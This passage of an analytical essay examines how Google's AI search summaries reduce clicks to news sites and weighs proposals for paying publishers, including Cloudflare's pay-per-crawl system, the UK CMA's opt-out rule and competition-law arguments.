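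On searches where Google produced a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. The summaries thus cut clicks by 38%, or 39.8% in a revised version of the paper. On searches that produced no summary, the two groups clicked at about the same rate, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, a far larger share than in Pew's data. Across all searches, they lowered clicks by about 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search.

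When the researchers later swapped the groups, the people who gained summaries began to click less and those who lost them began to click more. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that the losses were concentrated in searches for information. The researchers found no measurable change when people were looking for a particular website or something to buy. A newspaper should therefore keep most of the readers who search for it by name and lose more of those who search only for a piece of information, such as whether the local swimming pool is closing.

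This is the strongest evidence that AI answers reduce visits to websites. But the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and the experiment counted clicks to every kind of site. News sites may lose less traffic than average because, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*, news searches trigger fewer summaries. However, the experiment ended before Google redesigned its search box in May 2026 to invite longer questions. In Pew's data, summaries appeared on more than half of searches of ten words or more, so the redesign may well have made summaries more common. A third group in the experiment used AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, and made only 0.36 clicks per search, but so many of its members dropped out that the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

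*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides a much larger test, comparing search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not make them standard in the European Union until 2025. Visits to the German articles therefore give an idea of what would have happened to the English ones without AI Overviews.

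The average English article received 4,222 search visits per month before the launch and 3,559 after it, a fall of 15.7%. Over the same period, the German articles lost 10.8%. If the English articles had also lost 10.8%, they would have received about 3,764 visits per month each. They received 5.45% fewer than that, which is the researchers' estimate of the effect of AI Overviews. A comparison with French articles gives an estimate of 4.8%.

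The drop in English traffic after the launch was nearly three times the loss that the comparison supports attributing to AI. Part of the German decline may be seasonal, since the later period included the summer. Radsch offers no comparison for the declines at HuffPost and Business Insider, so AI may likewise account for only part of them.

The 5% figure understates the effect of seeing a summary, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and in 2024 Google showed summaries on a limited share of searches.

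### Google's reply

Google denies that its summaries harm websites. In 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said many users still click on links when a summary appears and predicted growth for high-quality content, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In July 2025 Google told NPR that Pew's method was flawed and that Google still sends websites billions of clicks every day. It said clicks from AI Overviews are higher quality because readers stay longer on the sites they open. Google also says people search more when they use its AI features.

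The billions of clicks prove little without an earlier figure for comparison. Even if the total held steady, news sites could have lost visits while other sites gained them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more commenting on Reddit, a discussion site that AI Overviews often link to, after users were exposed to the summaries.

The experiment tested Google's other two claims. People with and without summaries made about the same number of searches, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. Visit quality didn't differ measurably either. In both groups, about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. If summaries mostly prevented pointless visits, the extra visits in the group without them should have been of lower quality. Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside the summaries brought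 in only about 8% of all clicks, so being cited makes up for little of the lost traffic.

Publishers have made doubtful claims too. According to Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a group of news outlets told the UK's competition regulator that AI Overviews had reduced click-through rates by 89%, more than twice the reduction in the experiment.

### How much search traffic news sites have lost

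Search accounted for 19% of publishers' referrals in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019, according to Chartbeat data in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. For a while, such data seemed to support Google, but search's share can stay level while visits from search fall, if visits from other sources fall too. Radsch had pointed out in 2024 that referrals were already declining because Facebook had given news less prominence.

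Later figures are much worse for publishers. Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's decline, according to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which also uses Chartbeat's data. The digital publisher Ziff Davis reported a similar drop in November 2026, of about 37% in its unpaid Google referrals, according to *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026).

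The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of this decline AI Overviews explain. Search visits fell by about 20% in one year and 40% in the next, leaving about 48 of every 100. In the experiment, people without summaries made 23% more clicks than people with them. Adding 23% to the remaining 48 visits gives 59, so the summaries would account for 11 of the 52 lost visits, or about a fifth. The same difference means that people with summaries made 19% fewer clicks. If that 19% came off the original 100 visits, before anything else reduced the total, the summaries would account for over a third of the loss.

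Neither figure is precise, because the experiment covered different people, devices and websites from Chartbeat's data. The estimate also leaves out readers who stopped using Google and asked a chatbot instead, so the full effect of AI answers is probably larger. But AI Overviews alone are unlikely to explain most of the decline. Google also changes how it ranks sites, and the number of people searching for news rises and falls with events.

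Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that over two years, search referrals fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at sites with more than 100,000. This fits Radsch's concern for local and independent outlets. Axios suggests that larger publishers are better protected because readers know their names and visit them directly.

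### From lost visits to lost jobs

A 40% fall in search traffic reduces total traffic by much less. By autumn 2026, search supplied only 12% of North American publishers' page views, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Suppose a site has 100 page views, 12 of them from search, after losing 40% of its search traffic. Before the loss, it had 108 page views, 20 of them from search, so its total has fallen by about 7%. If ad prices stay the same, its advertising income also falls by about 7%.

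Chartbeat's overall figures are similar in size. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, an automated news summary, gives a 6% drop in publishers' total traffic between 2024 and 2025. Some publishers have also found readers elsewhere. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits and visits through privately shared links grew as search traffic declined.

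Some sites are in much worse trouble than an average suggests. A small publisher that got half of its page views from search and lost 60% of those would lose 30% of its total. If it depended on advertising, it could easily have to cut reporters. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell 90% following the launch of AI Overviews, according to Michigan Public. Interface points out that outlets with subscribers or public funding have more time to adapt.

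The evidence that lost income leads to lost reporting jobs comes mostly from companies' own statements. Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff in May 2025 and blamed falling traffic, according to KUNM. The explanation is believable, but much of the fall in its search traffic may have come before AI Overviews, and managers have a reason to blame layoffs on Google rather than on their own decisions.

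## 2024 to 2026: Charging AI companies and regulating Google

In her May 2024 brief *What Is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, Radsch proposed a way for publishers to earn money that would not depend on visits to their websites. She argued that publishers were focusing too narrowly on AI training, and that they should charge separately for three uses of their work and bargain as a group.

### What publishers could charge for

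An AI company needs text to build a model, and a publisher can sell it an archive. The company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text to make it better at a task such as summarising. Radsch thinks well-edited journalism is especially valuable for fine-tuning, because quality matters more than quantity. The company also needs fresh news for retrieval, each time the model looks up information to answer a question.

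Radsch suggests a higher, fixed fee for training and a retrieval price that changes with demand, as in an ad auction. A search company might bid for breaking news, or for local news from one region. The music industry already charges different fees for copying a song and for performing it. Separate prices would stop a publisher from giving away retrieval rights as part of a cheap training licence, when retrieval can replace a visit to its site.

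Radsch uses Google's February 2024 deal with Reddit as a benchmark. She puts the deal at $60 million and Reddit's audience at 50 million daily users, and concludes that Google paid about 83 cents per user per year. But $60 million divided by 50 million users is $1.20 per user. She seems to have divided the users by the dollars, which gives 0.83, though a count of about 72 million users would also produce her figure.

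Neither number is much help in pricing journalism, since Google was buying posts rather than users. Radsch expects news to be worth far more than Reddit's posts because it is more accurate. At $1.20 per user, a local paper with 10,000 daily readers would get $12,000 a year. Even at five times that rate, it would get $60,000, roughly enough to pay one reporter.

In the brief, Radsch also cites an estimate that each ChatGPT query cost 0.36 cents to run, and that an AI search had to cost well under 0.5 cents or Google's search business would become deeply unprofitable. That leaves less than 0.14 cents per search to pay all the sources for retrieval. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a summary reduced clicks to websites by 0.23 per search. If a publisher earns one cent in advertising from each visit, those clicks were worth 0.23 cents, so on these numbers Google could not have afforded to replace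 the lost advertising. The estimate is old and computing has become cheaper, so Google could probably pay more now, but Radsch is right to tell publishers to be realistic.

### Who gets the deals

When Radsch wrote the brief, OpenAI had signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde and other large publishers. It reportedly offered between $1 million and $5 million a year, and many of the deals seemed to last two years. According to press reports, some later deals were much larger, with News Corp getting more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI and the New York Times getting at least $20 million a year from Amazon.

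Radsch thinks such deals leave out small and local publishers because each contract takes lawyers and time, and one small paper adds little to an AI company's product. Perplexity's chief executive acknowledged that smaller publishers were not a priority. The terms are also mostly secret, so a paper that gets an offer cannot tell whether it is fair.

Later developments mostly support her. By July 2025, Radsch had found more than a dozen companies that connect AI developers with people with work to license, which should make small deals cheaper to arrange. But Cloudflare opened its payment system to a handful of major US publishers, and Microsoft started a marketplace with selected US publishers. Small papers may join later, but the new marketplaces started with the kind of publisher that could already get a private deal.

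In 2024, Radsch proposed that publishers bargain collectively. Competitors that agree on prices normally break competition law, so small publishers would need legislators' permission to negotiate together. She also favors Australia's 2021 bargaining code, under which an arbitrator can end a dispute by choosing one side's final offer. This gives both sides a reason to be moderate, since an extreme offer is likely to lose. The code covered search and social media, and Radsch wanted such laws to cover large AI companies too. She also suggested taxing generative AI firms to finance a compensation fund, which could pay publishers that no company wants to deal with.

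### How Cloudflare made refusal possible

A publisher cannot sell content that crawlers can take for free. Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt request to stay away, but Cloudflare can block them because requests to its customers' websites pass through its servers first.

When a request arrives, Cloudflare tries to work out whether it comes from a person or a crawler, and which company runs the crawler. Companies can prove that a crawler is theirs with a cryptographic signature. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers from newly registered sites unless the owner lets them in, while owners of existing sites have to switch the block on. Under pay per crawl, selected publishers can also set a price per page. If a crawler has not offered to pay, Cloudflare refuses the request and states the price, and the crawler can try again with an offer. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it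 to the publisher.

In September 2025 Cloudflare began letting sites say that they accept crawling for search but not for AI training. Radsch points out in the May 2026 paper that this depends on companies being truthful about what their crawlers are for. Crawlers are also getting harder to tell from people, because AI agents increasingly browse like humans.

Radsch was delighted with the original change. A block protects a page immediately, unlike a lawsuit, and she wrote in July 2025 that Cloudflare had given publishers back "control, consent, and compensation" and had done in weeks what policymakers had debated for years.

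However, a study by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman suggests that publishers may lose traffic when they block AI crawlers, because AI answers then mention them less. The study is summarised in *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank generally sceptical of antitrust intervention.

### The new middleman

Radsch was enthusiastic about Cloudflare's system, but she warned from the start that it could become dominant as Google's advertising tools had, partly because they were useful and everyone used them. Cloudflare decides which crawlers to trust and how payment works, and smaller licensing companies might not be able to compete. If Amazon, Fastly and other infrastructure companies each built their own system instead, small AI developers might not be able to afford to comply with them all.

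By May 2026 Radsch had a more specific complaint about the commission Cloudflare would take on AI companies' payments to publishers. Cloudflare would not disclose the rate, but two people with direct knowledge and podcast remarks by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, indicated that it would be 30%. A newspaper would receive $7,000 if an AI company paid $10,000 to crawl its site. Radsch compares the commission to the fees of Google's and Apple's app stores, which courts have found anticompetitive. She doubts that Microsoft's marketplace will force the commission down, because Google kept its power over ad prices despite competition from Facebook and Amazon.

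The comparison with Google's ad business is premature. Large publishers can still sell directly to AI companies, and Cloudflare has not yet shown that it can make those companies buy. Ten months after pay per crawl launched, Radsch's paper gave no figure for what any publisher had earned from it. For now, the bigger danger for a small newspaper is that no AI company pays it, which lower commissions would not fix.

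### The ten recommendations of May 2026

Most of the paper's ten recommendations try to prevent Cloudflare, or a successor, from repeating Google's history.

Several of Radsch's proposals would limit the power of buyers and middlemen. She wants competition authorities to block mergers that leave only a few AI companies buying content, and to watch licensing marketplaces for exclusive deals and excessive commissions. Dominant companies would have to treat publishers and small AI developers equally, and could not retaliate against those who complain.

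Other proposals concern crawling. AI companies would have to identify their crawlers, state their purpose, obey a site's machine-readable instructions and keep records that outsiders can audit, with penalties for evasion. Cloudflare and similar companies would have to publish their rules and how they share revenue. Public bodies would help modernise robots.txt so that a site could set different rules for training and retrieval.

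Radsch also wants governments and foundations to support open licensing systems and to give small publishers the security tools and crawler controls that large ones have. Her ten proposals do not explicitly include collective bargaining, which was central to the 2024 brief and would do more than better software to raise the price a small paper can charge AI companies.

The last two recommendations are about platforms in general. One would require owners of AI agents to disclose conflicts of interest and bar them from taking payments to skew an agent's advice. The other calls on Congress to repeal or reform Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That would do little to get publishers paid when their work is copied, because Section 230 already excludes intellectual property claims.

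The rule on crawlers is the most useful of the ten for publishers, because it would make a request legally binding and would cover sites that don't use Cloudflare. But a right to refuse only brings in money if the buyer needs that publisher's work.

### One Google crawler for two uses

Cloudflare's block doesn't help against Google, because a site that blocks the crawler behind AI Overviews also disappears from Google's search results. Since late 2023, publishers have been able to use a separate control, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of some of Google's other AI products, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews.

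Many publishers wanted regulators to make Google use separate crawlers, so that they could block one and admit the other. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered this and chose a cheaper remedy. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) argues that a setting inside Google's system can work just as well. Even with two crawlers, Google could pass pages from one part of the company to another, so someone would still have to check how it used them.

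### The UK rule

The CMA could act because it had given Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This status lets the regulator impose rules on a company without first proving that the company broke the law. The CMA first used that power on Google on 3 June 2026.

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers stop it from using pages collected for search to train its AI or for "grounding", the CMA's word for retrieval. This applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and products outside search such as Gemini. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in AI search results, give users a clear way to reach the original, and tell publishers how users engage with their work there. It may not lower a publisher's position in ordinary results for opting out.

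The rule covers AI output shown to people in the UK. It doesn't require Google to remove text that its models have already learned from. Google isn't allowed to get around an opt-out by obtaining the pages elsewhere, but the CMA still lets it use open-source datasets, which may contain the same articles. Publishers objected that this could defeat their opt-outs, and the CMA replied that such datasets are available to anyone.

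Most of these obligations take effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice's publication, including the ban on retaliation and the right to withhold a whole section of a site. The right to withhold single pages follows in March 2027 because Google said it needed nine months to build the control.

Google had already acted on part of this. It began testing an opt-out with some UK sites in June and made it available worldwide on 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). Google warns in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI features. At the August launch, site owners could see how often their pages appeared in those features but not how many people clicked.

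Radsch called the rule a first step. Her centre had lobbied for the ban on retaliation and for early action on publishers' complaints. She thought Google's plan for a worldwide control made the decision important far beyond Britain, but she found the timetable too slow for publishers that were already losing money. She said Google would have nine months after 3 December to comply, and it might be late 2027 before anyone knew whether the rule worked.

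She misread the timetable. The nine months run from 3 June, so Google has to finish by March 2027. It must report to the CMA every six months during the first year and publish at least a summary, so some evidence should be available by mid-2027. Her complaint still has some force. The Financial Times and two publishers' trade bodies told the CMA that even six months was longer than Google needed, because it could build the main control on its existing systems.

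A more serious problem is that one publisher gains little by opting out, because Google can often write the same summary from a rival's article. The summary still appears above the publisher's link and takes clicks, and the publisher loses its chance of being linked in the summary. Google would have trouble answering only if most of the outlets with the story withdrew. The opt-out would therefore be much stronger if publishers could use it together, which is another reason for the collective bargaining that Radsch proposed in 2024.

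The rule lets publishers opt out but does not currently entitle them to payment. Publishers told the CMA that they might feel unable to opt out in practice, and some asked it to start work on payment terms immediately. The CMA preferred to see first whether the new controls led to better deals. In a July 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the CMA was ready to work on "payment for content if needed".

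### Brazil and the European Union

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated Google's use of news from 2019 to 2024. Its economists found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took, and its investigators recommended closing the case. But in April 2026 its tribunal voted unanimously to continue with a wider investigation that includes AI Overviews, as Radsch's centre had asked. A Brazilian lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* says Brazilian courts have less settled law than EU courts on companies that exploit their trading partners.

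The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse, and whether Google has access to content that rival AI developers cannot get on similar terms. Both cases were still open in summer 2026.

France's competition authority has pursued Google since 2020 for refusing to negotiate payment for news excerpts. A Paris appeals court held that publishers were entitled to a genuine negotiation, but not necessarily to payment. In 2024 the authority penalised Google again, partly for using news in its chatbot without telling publishers or giving them a separate way to opt out.

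### Can competition law get publishers paid?

ICLE accepts that AI Overviews reduce clicks but argues that competition authorities should not be responsible for compensating publishers. Competition law restrains companies with market power, but a new chatbot company without any could summarise the same articles and do just as much harm. Google could offer its summaries only in a separate app, where it isn't dominant. It could also pay only a few large publishers, which is generally legal. ICLE would leave payment to copyright law and have competition authorities examine whether Google's summaries keep rival AI companies from reaching users.

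Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton, of Yale, believe that Google's treatment of publishers is itself a competition problem. They start from monopsony, which is market power held by a buyer. Publishers supply the pages that Google needs for its search index, and Google sends them visits in exchange. Because Google has a monopoly in search, publishers cannot get most of those visits elsewhere. Google now also uses the pages for AI without giving publishers anything more in return, and it sends them fewer visits than before.

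On this view, Google also ties two transactions together, because a publisher that wants to appear in search must also supply content to Google's AI. In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton argue that both practices break US monopoly law, and that EU law separately forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or conditions. No US regulator has acted on this, but Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg sued Google on similar grounds in 2025.

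This answers ICLE where Google Search is concerned. The UK, EU and Brazilian authorities are worried that Google uses its power in search to obtain content for AI, and two of ICLE's three examples remove that feature. If Google put its summaries in a separate app and let publishers refuse to supply it, the tie between search and AI would be gone, and so would most of the case. Competition law cannot help against a small chatbot company, but that is no reason to let a monopolist impose its terms.

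ICLE is right, however, that ending the tie wouldn't guarantee payment, because a publisher that is free to refuse may still receive no offer. Singh and Scott Morton recognise that an opt-in may not be enough, and also consider limited collective bargaining and prices set by a court or regulator. Those remedies come much closer to guaranteeing payment, but someone would have to decide how much an article is worth to an AI answer, and the Reddit example shows how hard that is.

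The objection therefore weakens Radsch's programme most where she relies on competition authorities to make AI companies pay. The authorities may be able to act against Google, but they have little power over Perplexity or a new chatbot, and blocking mergers won't oblige either to buy a licence. The objection doesn't affect her proposals for identifiable crawlers, binding instructions and a compensation fund, because legislators could apply them to companies of any size. It also doesn't affect the copyright suits, which are the main basis for publishers' claims against OpenAI and other AI companies that lack Google's power in search.
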